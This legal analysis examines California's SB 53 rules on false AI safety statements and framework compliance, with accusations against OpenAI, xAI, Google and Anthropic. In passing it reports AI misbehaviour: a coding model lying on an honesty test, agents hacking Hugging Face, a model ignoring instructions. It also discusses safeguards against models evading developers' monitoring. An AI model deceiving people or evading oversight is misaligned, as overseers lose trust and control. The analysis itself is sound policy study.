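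Pointing to its safeguards would be a better defence for the developer than claiming sincerity. The biologists measured what the model *can* do, but the risk also depends on safeguards. If the developer had since added a filter that blocked almost all dangerous questions, the biologists' finding and the developer's belief could both be right. The Attorney General would then need evidence about the filter, such as a report that testers had got past it. The strength of the case therefore depends on what else the developer knew when it published the sentence.

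"Safety is our priority" is almost certainly puffery, and a claim that it is false would be very unlikely to succeed. The Attorney General would have to show that the sentence has a definite meaning that evidence could contradict, and it is hard to say what that meaning is. Even an email in which a manager cut a safety test short to meet a launch date would show only that the company put the launch ahead of safety once.

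A vague safety statement becomes testable when the developer adds a factual claim. "Safety is our priority, so we never release a model before outside biologists have tested it" is false if the company has released one without the test. In his complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety, but the assurances he calls misleading are more concrete. He says OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. "Robust" is vague, but whether anyone was monitoring the models on a given day is a matter of fact.

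Suppose a developer says "We test where appropriate", but the biologists did not test this model because the developer decided that the test was unnecessary. The statement is true if the developer tests some models and decides case by case. The Attorney General could prove it false only by showing that the developer never tests. He could argue that it is misleading because "where appropriate" implies that someone considers whether to test each model, and nobody did.

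He could also point to where the sentence appears, since readers of a particular model's system card might take it to mean that the developer had tested that model. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted that readers infer less investigation from a vague opinion than from a precise one, and the same is surely true of a vague description. A court would probably blame the reader for inferring a two-week test from these four words. The state would do better to argue that the sentence is too empty for a compliant framework or transparency report than to argue that it is untrue.

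### False statements and broken promises

Now suppose the developer runs out of time, releases the model without the biologists' test and admits this in the system card. Everything it has written is true, but it has still broken its framework, which SB 53 penalises separately. The Attorney General would not have to prove that anyone was misled or that the failure was material, and the good-faith exception would not apply, because it covers only the two bans.

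Conversely, a developer can follow its testing procedure and still make a false statement, for example by running every test it promised and then misreporting a score.

A promise could be false from the beginning if the developer never intended to keep it. The reasoning about insincere opinions applies well here, since a promise is a statement of what the speaker intends. But a missed test is poor evidence of what the developer intended a year earlier, when it may have expected to run the test. The Attorney General would need evidence from the time of publication, such as a budget with no money for biologists. He would rarely have a reason to look for that evidence, because he can seek a penalty for the missed test anyway.

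Whether a broken promise is also a false statement can depend on its wording. "We will test every model" is a promise, while "we test every model" describes the company's current practice. If the company stops testing but leaves the second sentence on its website, the sentence becomes untrue. The Attorney General could argue that the company keeps making the statement for as long as the page is online, and the company could answer that it made the statement once, when it was true. SB 53 has no rule on this point.

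The two violations most often occur together when a developer misses a commitment and then reports that it complied. "We followed our framework" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the developer did not follow the framework. A careful developer would write "we believe we followed our framework", especially if its defence rests on a loose reading of a word such as "release". Omnicare wrote something very similar about its contracts. If the *Omnicare* tests apply, this statement of belief would not be false merely because a court later rejected the developer's reading, but it would be misleading if nobody at the developer had checked the framework before the release, or if its own compliance staff had advised that the reading was wrong.

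## When does good faith excuse a wrong statement?

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith depends on what the developer believed and intended, while reasonableness depends on whether a sensible person in the developer's position, with the same information and the same chance to get more, could have made the statement.

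The excuse therefore covers neither a sincere but careless developer nor an insincere one whose evidence happens to look good. If an executive calls a model safe because of favourable test results but privately thinks the tests are worthless, her statement may look reasonable from outside, but she did not make it in good faith. The act does not define good faith or reasonableness. Reasonableness will probably decide most cases, because a court can examine tests and dates more easily than beliefs.

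### A late amendment

Amendments of 5 September 2025 added the exception, and the Assembly passed the bill a week later, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. In its floor analysis of 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exception among thirteen recent changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave one reason for the whole list, "to address opposition concerns", and none specific to the exception.

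In a letter quoted in the same analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised some of those concerns. They objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", which they thought might punish "good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The final act contains no such period.

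These groups were writing about the amended bill, which already included the exception, so they evidently did not think the exception protected good-faith developers from every kind of penalty. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate how harsh a bill is, so their letter is only modest evidence of what the act means, but the act's text supports their reading.

### What the exception leaves out

The exception covers only the two bans because it begins "This subdivision does not apply", and the subdivision contains no other duties. The duties to follow the framework and to publish a transparency report are in other subdivisions, which have no such exception. Even if a developer acts in good faith, it has failed to follow its framework if it skips a promised test because an employee misread the calendar.

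Good faith could still help that developer in two ways. The size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", and a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe than a deliberate one. The Attorney General can also decide not to sue.

It is harder to tell which duty applies when a required document contains a mistake. Suppose an employee preparing a transparency report types 10 where the test result was 40, and a colleague checks the report carefully but misses the error. The Attorney General could call this a false statement, in which case the good-faith exception might excuse it. He could also argue that the report fails to summarise the real results, so it is not a "compliant document" and the exception is irrelevant. The second argument fits the law's wording, but it would mean the exception rarely applied to the documents where developers make their most detailed safety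 claims. A court would more likely treat a wrong entry as a false statement and a missing entry as a failure to publish.

### Can a reasonable reading count as compliance?

A developer accused of breaking its framework can also argue that the framework was ambiguous and that it complied by following one reasonable reading. If this argument succeeds, the developer doesn't need the good-faith exception. OpenAI relied on ambiguity in this way in the first public dispute under the act.

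The argument is partly right. If a framework requires a test before "release", and the word most naturally means general release, a developer that tests after giving the model to a few customers but before general release has complied, whether or not it acted in good faith. But if "release" could also plausibly mean giving the model to any customer, and the court prefers that reading, the developer needs the court to accept its own reading because it was reasonable, even though it was not the best.

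There are reasonable grounds for accepting it. Frameworks use technical terms, and the people who wrote a framework know what they meant by its terms. It also seems unfair to fine a company for choosing between two meanings when nobody had told it which was correct.

The reasons against automatically deferring to the company's reading are stronger. The company chose the words and could have defined "release" in a sentence. Under California contract law, uncertainty that other rules of interpretation don't resolve is resolved against the party that caused it. A framework is not a contract, but the public has even less chance than a contracting party to ask for clearer wording. Automatic deference would also add a kind of reasonableness exception that the legislature didn't include in the duty to follow the framework, and it would most benefit the companies that write the vaguest frameworks.

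A court would probably read the document as an informed reader would, and give some weight to how the developer had used the disputed word before. A reading that the developer wrote down and applied to three earlier models is more convincing than one that first appears in its reply to an accusation. If the court rejects the developer's reading, the missed test is a breach of the framework, but the statement "we followed our framework" may be excused because the developer honestly and reasonably believed it.

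### Who has to prove good faith?

SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, so California's general rules apply. Under section 500 of the state's Evidence Code, each side must prove the facts that its own claim or defence depends on. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to an exemption in *Simpson Strong-Tie Company v. Gore* (2010), a dispute over an advertisement, and put the burden of proof on the party claiming the exemption. On that approach, the Attorney General must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer must then prove that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

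This division is also practical because the developer has the test records and emails and knows who approved the statement. Without it, the Attorney General would have to prove that nobody at the company had an adequate reason to believe the statement was true.

A developer could cite section 521 of the same code, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that someone else took too little care. It could also cite an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in which the committee described the exception as clarifying that a false or misleading statement "does not include" a reasonable one made in good faith. On that reading, bad faith or unreasonableness is part of the violation, and the state must prove it. But elsewhere in the same analysis the committee described the change as "exempting" such statements, and the final text puts the exception in its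 own paragraph, after the bans.

The whistleblower part of the act does assign the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The legislature may have had to spell out this rule because it demands more than the usual civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more likely true than not. That explanation is simpler than the one a developer might infer, that the legislature says so when it wants developers to carry a burden.

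The developer therefore probably has to prove both good faith and reasonableness, to the usual standard. This would matter most when there are few records. If a court can't tell whether anyone checked a claim before publication, the developer would lose.

### Four wrong statements

Suppose a developer hires outside biologists, gives them the finished model for two weeks, and accurately reports their conclusion that it gives novices no significant help with making a pathogen. Six months later, a university team gets far more useful answers from the model by breaking each question into small steps. The developer's statement was wrong, but the good-faith exception seems designed for honest errors like this one, made after careful testing.

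The Attorney General could best reply that competent testers already knew the trick. If other developers had been using it for a year, two weeks of testing without it might not have been reasonable. Once the developer learns of the university's result, it loses its protection for new statements, so it could not repeat the old conclusion in its next system card. The act lets developers amend incident reports when they learn more, but it has no similar provision for transparency reports.

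Another developer publishes the same conclusion without testing. Its chief executive sincerely believes it because the company's previous model was harmless. The exception also requires the statement to be reasonable, and this one probably isn't, since new models often have abilities that their predecessors lacked. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". It was describing how developers build and release models, but a court could sensibly expect the same care in statements about mass-casualty weapons.

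The inference might be reasonable if the new model were a smaller, weaker version of one that biologists had tested a month earlier. The developer would be safer still if it said that it was relying on an inference.

**Reliance on legal advice.** A developer's framework requires it to test a model before release. In February, its lawyer advises that "release" means general release. The developer gives the model to selected customers in March, tests it in April, and reports that it followed the framework. The advice is good evidence of good faith if the lawyer knew all the facts and gave an independent opinion. It is much weaker evidence if an executive asked for a memo to justify a decision already made.

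Legal advice does not by itself make an interpretation reasonable, and a lawyer who interprets "release" competently may know nothing about whether a biological test was adequate. A company that relies on legal advice in court also generally has to disclose that advice to the other side, including any awkward earlier drafts or warnings that bear on it.

Before a launch, an executive tells the safety team not to send her the biological test results until the following week. She then tells a journalist, "I have seen no evidence that this model is dangerous." Her statement is literally true, but it suggests that she has looked for evidence.

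A court could find bad faith by borrowing the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. If the executive had merely been too busy to read the results, bad faith would be harder to show, but her statement would probably still be unreasonable, because she could have read them in an afternoon.

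The company would also struggle to use her ignorance as a defense. SB 53 regulates statements by the developer, which is normally a company, and California law generally treats a company as having notice of what its employees know and ought to pass on. The act also requires a large developer to share with its officers and directors, at least once a quarter, the safety concerns that covered employees have raised through its internal reporting process. It need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

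### What advertising and securities law expect

Two older bodies of American law show how much stricter or more lenient the good-faith exception could have been. The table applies the exception and the two older rules to a claim that turns out to be wrong.

| The speaker | SB 53 | Federal advertising law | Securities law on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was honest and had good evidence | Excused | Can still be liable if the claim misleads consumers on a material point | Protected |
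| Was honest but had little evidence | Not excused | Liable | Protected |
| Knew that the claim was false | Not excused | Liable | Protected in some courts, if the company added meaningful warnings |

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, expects a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence is enough depends on factors such as the kind of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of checking it, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the company must have at least that much. For example, a developer that wrote "two weeks of expert testing found no danger" would need to have had experts do two weeks of testing.

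This is a good model for interpreting "reasonable under the circumstances". The potential harm from a false claim about pathogens is enormous, and a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it. Requiring the evidence beforehand is equally useful, because it stops a company from publishing first and looking for support after someone complains. SB 53 is more forgiving in that it considers a company's good faith, which is no defence to a charge of deceptive advertising.

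Securities law is more lenient about predictions. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Congress wanted companies to be able to share forecasts without being sued whenever one turned out to be wrong. The protection doesn't cover statements about present or past facts, enforcement actions by the federal regulator, or certain settings, such as a company's first sale of shares to the public.

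SB 53 has no separate rule for forecasts. A developer that predicts "our next model will not be able to help make a pathogen" must sincerely believe the prediction and have a reasonable basis for it. A warning that predictions can be wrong may make the statement less misleading, but it can't replace the evidence. This is stricter than federal securities law, where Congress protected some forecasts because it was worried about private lawsuits. The stricter treatment fits SB 53 because only the Attorney General can enforce it.

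### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York first chose a rule closer to the securities model. Its original act banned only false or misleading statements that a developer "knowingly" made in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has California's two bans and its exception, almost word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

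The replacement is stricter on careless developers, because the state no longer has to show that they knew a statement was false. It also covers interviews and blog posts, but unlike the old ban, it doesn't expressly include omissions.

New York's exception may also become clearer than California's. Unlike any California agency, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act. It could use them to explain what evidence a developer needs before calling a model safe.

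The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same exception, also limited to false and misleading statements. The penalty clause in the engrossed bill lists a failure to follow the framework separately, as California's does. The main difference is that large developers in Illinois will need an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the act's requirements and the reasons for them. A developer that has just read about such deviations can hardly claim in good faith that it has complied. A report that finds none would help the developer show that its belief was reasonable.

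Both states apply a different rule to simple facts. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom officials can contact, and an agency can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to correct false information in it. There is no good-faith exception, but the company gets notice and a hearing, and it can stop the fines by fixing the mistake. For these minor filings, this resembles the chance to correct errors that industry groups requested in California.

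In the European Union, good faith has played almost the opposite role. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies might need time to carry out the whole code. If they did not do so immediately after signing, the Commission's AI Office would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments, but would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them.

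This leniency covered unkept commitments, which SB 53's exception does not. It did not extend to a company that falsely claimed to have finished the work. A signatory did not have to prove that its delay was reasonable, but the words "not necessarily" left the AI Office free to object.

The Commission lost little by being patient, because it could not yet enforce the rules. According to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules applied from 2 August 2025, but became enforceable only in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for existing ones. For signatories, the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code.

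Since August 2026, the test for a fine has come from the AI Act itself, which allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". A provider that was both honest and careful should therefore escape a fine. This test is close to SB 53's combination of good faith and reasonableness, but it also covers the provider's duties beyond its statements, and the Commission has to find negligence rather than the provider having to prove care. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a fine under this test.

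### Is the exception a good idea?

The best argument for a good-faith exception is that the public needs developers to say what they think before they are certain. Tests of dangerous abilities are immature, and careful teams can reach different answers about the same model. Without an exception, a developer that published a tentative finding would take on a legal risk that a competitor could avoid by staying silent. The most useful disclosures, such as an early estimate of how much a model helps with a new kind of attack, would be among the riskiest.

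An employee who candidly says that a model is far more dangerous than most experts believe has less protection under the exception than one who repeats the consensus, because other people decide whether a statement was reasonable. A commenter in the forum discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that fear of liability would be worst for people whose views went against prevailing opinion, and compared the problem to debates about COVID-19. A court could reduce this problem by asking whether the speaker had evidence rather than whether most experts agreed.

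Critics can fairly reply that honest developers already had several protections, since the bans cover only material errors, penalties depend on severity, and sincere opinions are often not false. The good-faith exception mainly adds an excuse for wrong statements of fact, which are the easiest kind for a developer to check. It also gives a well-funded defendant another issue to contest, with most of the evidence in its own files.

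Another danger is that "reasonable" will come to mean "normal for the industry". If every large developer tests for three days when three weeks are needed, each can defend itself by citing the others. Courts have long refused to treat common practice as conclusive proof of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs carried them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

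On balance, the exception seems worth having because it is narrow and does not protect careless statements. The protections that critics mention mostly reduce a penalty or depend on the Attorney General's restraint, but a researcher deciding whether to publish a tentative result wants to know beforehand that an honest mistake will be lawful. The exception can assure her of that only if she can tell what counts as reasonable. A rule requiring a developer to have evidence suited to its claim before publication would make this clear, without excusing the executive who left the results unread.

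## What happened when developers were accused of breaking their own frameworks?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating the law. The group said OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for this model, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the case could become the first test of the law.

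### The disputed words

The promise at issue comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety policy. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

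For each threshold, OpenAI lists the risks and the safeguards it requires. A model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity could help criminals attack more victims. It could also evade OpenAI's monitoring and other technical limits, which would make every other risk harder to control. The framework addresses this second risk by calling for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

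OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time. The model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It solved 80% of the scenarios that required attacking a simulated network, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

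OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Its safeguards against misuse by outsiders included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatically monitoring conversations, and checking the identity of people who often used its riskier abilities. It had much less protection against misalignment. It monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and admitted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient. OpenAI then explained in a note why it did not think it needed more.

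| Source | Decisive words | Role in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | When a model could defeat OpenAI's own controls |
| Framework, list of requirements | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company | What OpenAI must do once a model is High for cybersecurity |
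| System card, note on the wording | Safeguards are needed when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's reading of the requirement |
| System card, on its tests | "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" | How well OpenAI could check its own condition |

Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

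### The two arguments

The Midas Project's argument appears in Nolan's report and in Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the group's own findings. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models that are High for cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. It did not put the required safeguards in place.
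4. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its framework, so OpenAI violated the law.

OpenAI disputes the first step. Its own argument, drawn from the system card and its statement to Nolan, goes like this:

1. The safeguards against misalignment address the risk that a model will defeat OpenAI's controls.
2. That risk arises only when high cyber ability comes together with long-range autonomy.
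3. GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and internal experts confirmed this.
4. The framework therefore did not require the safeguards, and OpenAI complied.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

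Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it beforehand, and that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

### Which reading fits the framework?

OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework describes its safeguards as "risk-specific", and OpenAI selects them by first identifying the plausible ways harm could happen. A safeguard against a model defeating the company's controls adds no protection if the model can't act alone for long enough to defeat them.

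But OpenAI put the words "in conjunction with" in the description of the risk, not in the list of requirements. It introduced the list as safeguards "for those thresholds", and the threshold for High cyber ability does not mention autonomy. The requirements also have conditions of their own. Protections against misuse apply to external deployment, and protections against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, it could have listed it alongside these.

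Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists abilities that need more research, including long-range autonomy. The autonomy entry requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that the list contains only "potential" responses, and that this one applies once a model has become autonomous. But the autonomy entry isn't limited to a "discovered" ability, as the entry on models that undermine their safeguards is. Any misalignment reports OpenAI wrote for its earlier models that were High for biology, or records of a decision that none were needed, would show how it understood the entry before the dispute.

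The most damaging passage for OpenAI lists arguments the company can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it needed to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, along with details of how well the safeguards worked and how much risk remained. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, there would be little point in listing a lack of autonomy as a way to meet it.

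At least one outside reader understood the framework much as the Midas Project did, long before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, said that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The word "probably" helps OpenAI a little, because it shows that even a careful reader had some doubt. Still, the Midas Project's reading is better, and a court should adopt it if it interprets the framework as an informed reader would.

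### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

If a court accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the company's compliance would depend on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do alone. The evidence in the system card is mixed.

OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out its weakness and break in. Earlier models had needed a hint to do this. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

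OpenAI's definitions also overlap awkwardly. A model can be rated High because it automates attacks from start to finish, and it has long-range autonomy if it can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. A model rated High for that reason would come close to meeting OpenAI's extra condition automatically. The overlap is only partial, because a model can also be rated High for automatically finding and exploiting important weaknesses in software.

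However, the simulated networks had no defenders who might have disrupted the attack. The model failed two of the harder scenarios, including one in which it had to evade detection. It also solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, a security company. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. Defeating OpenAI's monitoring over a long period would probably be harder than any of these tests.

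OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but treated it as not autonomous enough because it had no evidence that it was, while admitting that it had no robust test of autonomy. Being cautious about only one of these uncertainties is a poor way to manage a serious risk, but it is not clearly a breach, because the framework leaves room for expert judgement and does not tell OpenAI to assume autonomy when in doubt. The Attorney General would have to prove that the model was autonomous enough, or that nobody at OpenAI had made a real assessment. Both would be hard to prove, so the meaning of the framework matters more than the test results.

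### Can a system card clarify a framework?

OpenAI said its note explained what the framework had always meant. A company may explain its own wording at any time, and doing so publicly on the day of the release is better than doing so privately or months later. But an explanation doesn't change what the words meant to readers beforehand. If the framework already required the safeguards, the note only shows that OpenAI read it differently.

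The note would be stronger evidence if earlier documents supported it, such as drafts from April 2025 that made autonomy a condition. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. This may be true, since it had never before treated a model as High for cybersecurity and may never have had to apply the rule, but it also means OpenAI noticed the ambiguity only when the rule was about to become inconvenient.

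OpenAI would struggle to argue instead that the note amended the framework within the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a change. It left the framework as it was and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Saying that the note changed the rule would also contradict the claim that the rule had never required the safeguards.

Timing is another problem for that defence. The disputed safeguards concern use inside the company, and OpenAI listed GPT-5.3-Codex among the models it already used internally. Even if the note was a valid amendment, it wouldn't excuse a failure to protect that earlier use unless OpenAI had made the change before that use began. OpenAI published the note on release day, so the change may have come weeks too late.

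### Breach, falsity and good faith

To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the Attorney General would need the better reading of the framework and would also have to show that the company used the model internally on a "large scale", a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI's description of its system for monitoring internal Codex use as "large-scale" gives him some evidence of this. Its admission about the quality of that monitoring would help show that the safeguards were missing.

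OpenAI might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was not its framework under SB 53. The company wrote it before the law existed, to deal with harms far above the law's threshold, such as thousands of deaths. Three months after the dispute began, it published a separate document for regulators. But SB 53 required large developers to have a compliant framework from 1 January 2026. If the Preparedness Framework was not that framework, OpenAI would need to identify another one or admit that it had published none.

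If the Preparedness Framework did count and internal use was extensive, OpenAI probably breached it, and good faith would not excuse that violation.

The case that OpenAI made a false statement would be weaker. The most obvious candidate is its claim to be "activating the associated safeguards", which on the Midas Project's reading was only partly true. A spokesperson also told Nolan that the model had completed "our full testing and governance process". But OpenAI disclosed the missing safeguards in the same system card and gave its reason for omitting them, so the card might have misled someone who read only the introduction, but not someone who reached the section on misalignment.

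The spokesperson's statement that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" is an opinion. It would be misleading if nobody had checked, or if the company's own lawyers had disagreed, but there is no public evidence of either. The note suggests that somebody did consider the requirement.

OpenAI also has a reasonable claim to the good-faith exception for these statements. It disclosed the problem, admitted the limits of its tests and consulted its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards. Its interpretation was probably wrong, but an honest person could have held it. That assessment would reverse if internal messages showed that staff had understood the safeguards to be mandatory and that someone had proposed the narrower interpretation to avoid a delay.

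### The Attorney General's response

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, some experts asked whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, which are meant to protect against misalignment in large-scale internal use, Fortune (2026) reported. The hack involved experimental models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, but it makes the risk that those safeguards address much harder to dismiss.

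The state opened an investigation of the hack in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office then subpoenaed OpenAI. In announcing the subpoena, the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

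In his November lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That sounds like a violation of SB 53, but he sued under other laws. According to Barmann, OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, penalty or settlement over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has revised the disputed wording, as it said it would.

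### The missing risk tiers

By September, the Midas Project had a second complaint about OpenAI, based on the *Frontier Governance Framework* the company had published for regulators in May. The framework uses nearly the same threshold of deaths and damage as SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three for each.

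OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It instead published results under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

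This accusation looks harder to answer than the one in February. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its commitment. If it assigned them privately, it still had to summarise the results in its transparency reports, at least for the risks that SB 53 covers. The law clearly covers loss of control, though it may not cover harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's best defence is that its published tests gave readers the same information under different headings. This defence might work for cyberattacks and biological weapons. GPT-6 Astra, for example, received the Preparedness Framework's highest rating for cyber ability, so readers lost little from the missing tier. For loss of control, OpenAI would have to point to an equivalent assessment elsewhere, and the Midas Project says there isn't one.

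### xAI, Google and Anthropic

Gallagher describes three complaints against other developers. The first predates SB 53, so it concerns a voluntary promise. In August 2025, xAI published a full version of its framework, six months after its own deadline by Gallagher's count. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

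xAI's reply was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. Because xAI had published a number, it could not argue about what counted as too dishonest, and was left to argue about which models the number covered. The framework would have been even harder to escape if xAI had listed any exemptions in advance. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

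Google's case arose after SB 53 took effect. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later said that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

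A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document similar to a system card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update. If so, the first reply was wrong, and Google may have published its transparency report a week late. But the timing and the scores don't prove this, because longer reasoning can raise a score on puzzles considerably without a new model. Google may also have run the tests its framework required without publishing them at once. Records of which model answered users' questions that week would show whether Deep Think was already using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

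The complaint against Anthropic is that it changed a promise rather than broke one. Gallagher objects that the company's separate compliance document for SB 53 sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards, while its detailed commitments remain in its voluntary policy, where it was free to drop the promise to pause development. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the promise by saying the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

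Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. He said the policy had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to such abilities could force a costly slowdown. He did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. OpenAI faced similar pressure when it had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous. Dropping the promise eases the pressure, because a company that has not agreed to stop loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous. But it also leaves the public with no commitment to enforce when the company does admit it.

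## Why is falsity hard to prove, and do the penalties deter it?

To win a penalty for a false safety statement, the Attorney General has to prove what the developer said, what it did, and that the two differ materially. If the developer claims good faith, it probably has to prove that claim, but the Attorney General still needs evidence to answer it. What a developer says is mostly public, but most of the other evidence is in the developer's own files, which SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect.

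### The chain of proof

Suppose a system card states that outside biologists tested a new model for two weeks, but they spent only one afternoon on it. The table traces the evidence for this claim.

| The Attorney General must show | Main evidence | Who holds it | What SB 53 requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer said | The system card | The public | Publish it |
| What the developer did | Contracts, invoices, access logs, the biologists' notes | The developer and the biologists | Summarise the test and its results, but not keep or hand over the records |
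| That the two differ | The same records, and someone who can interpret them | The developer and outside experts | Nothing more |
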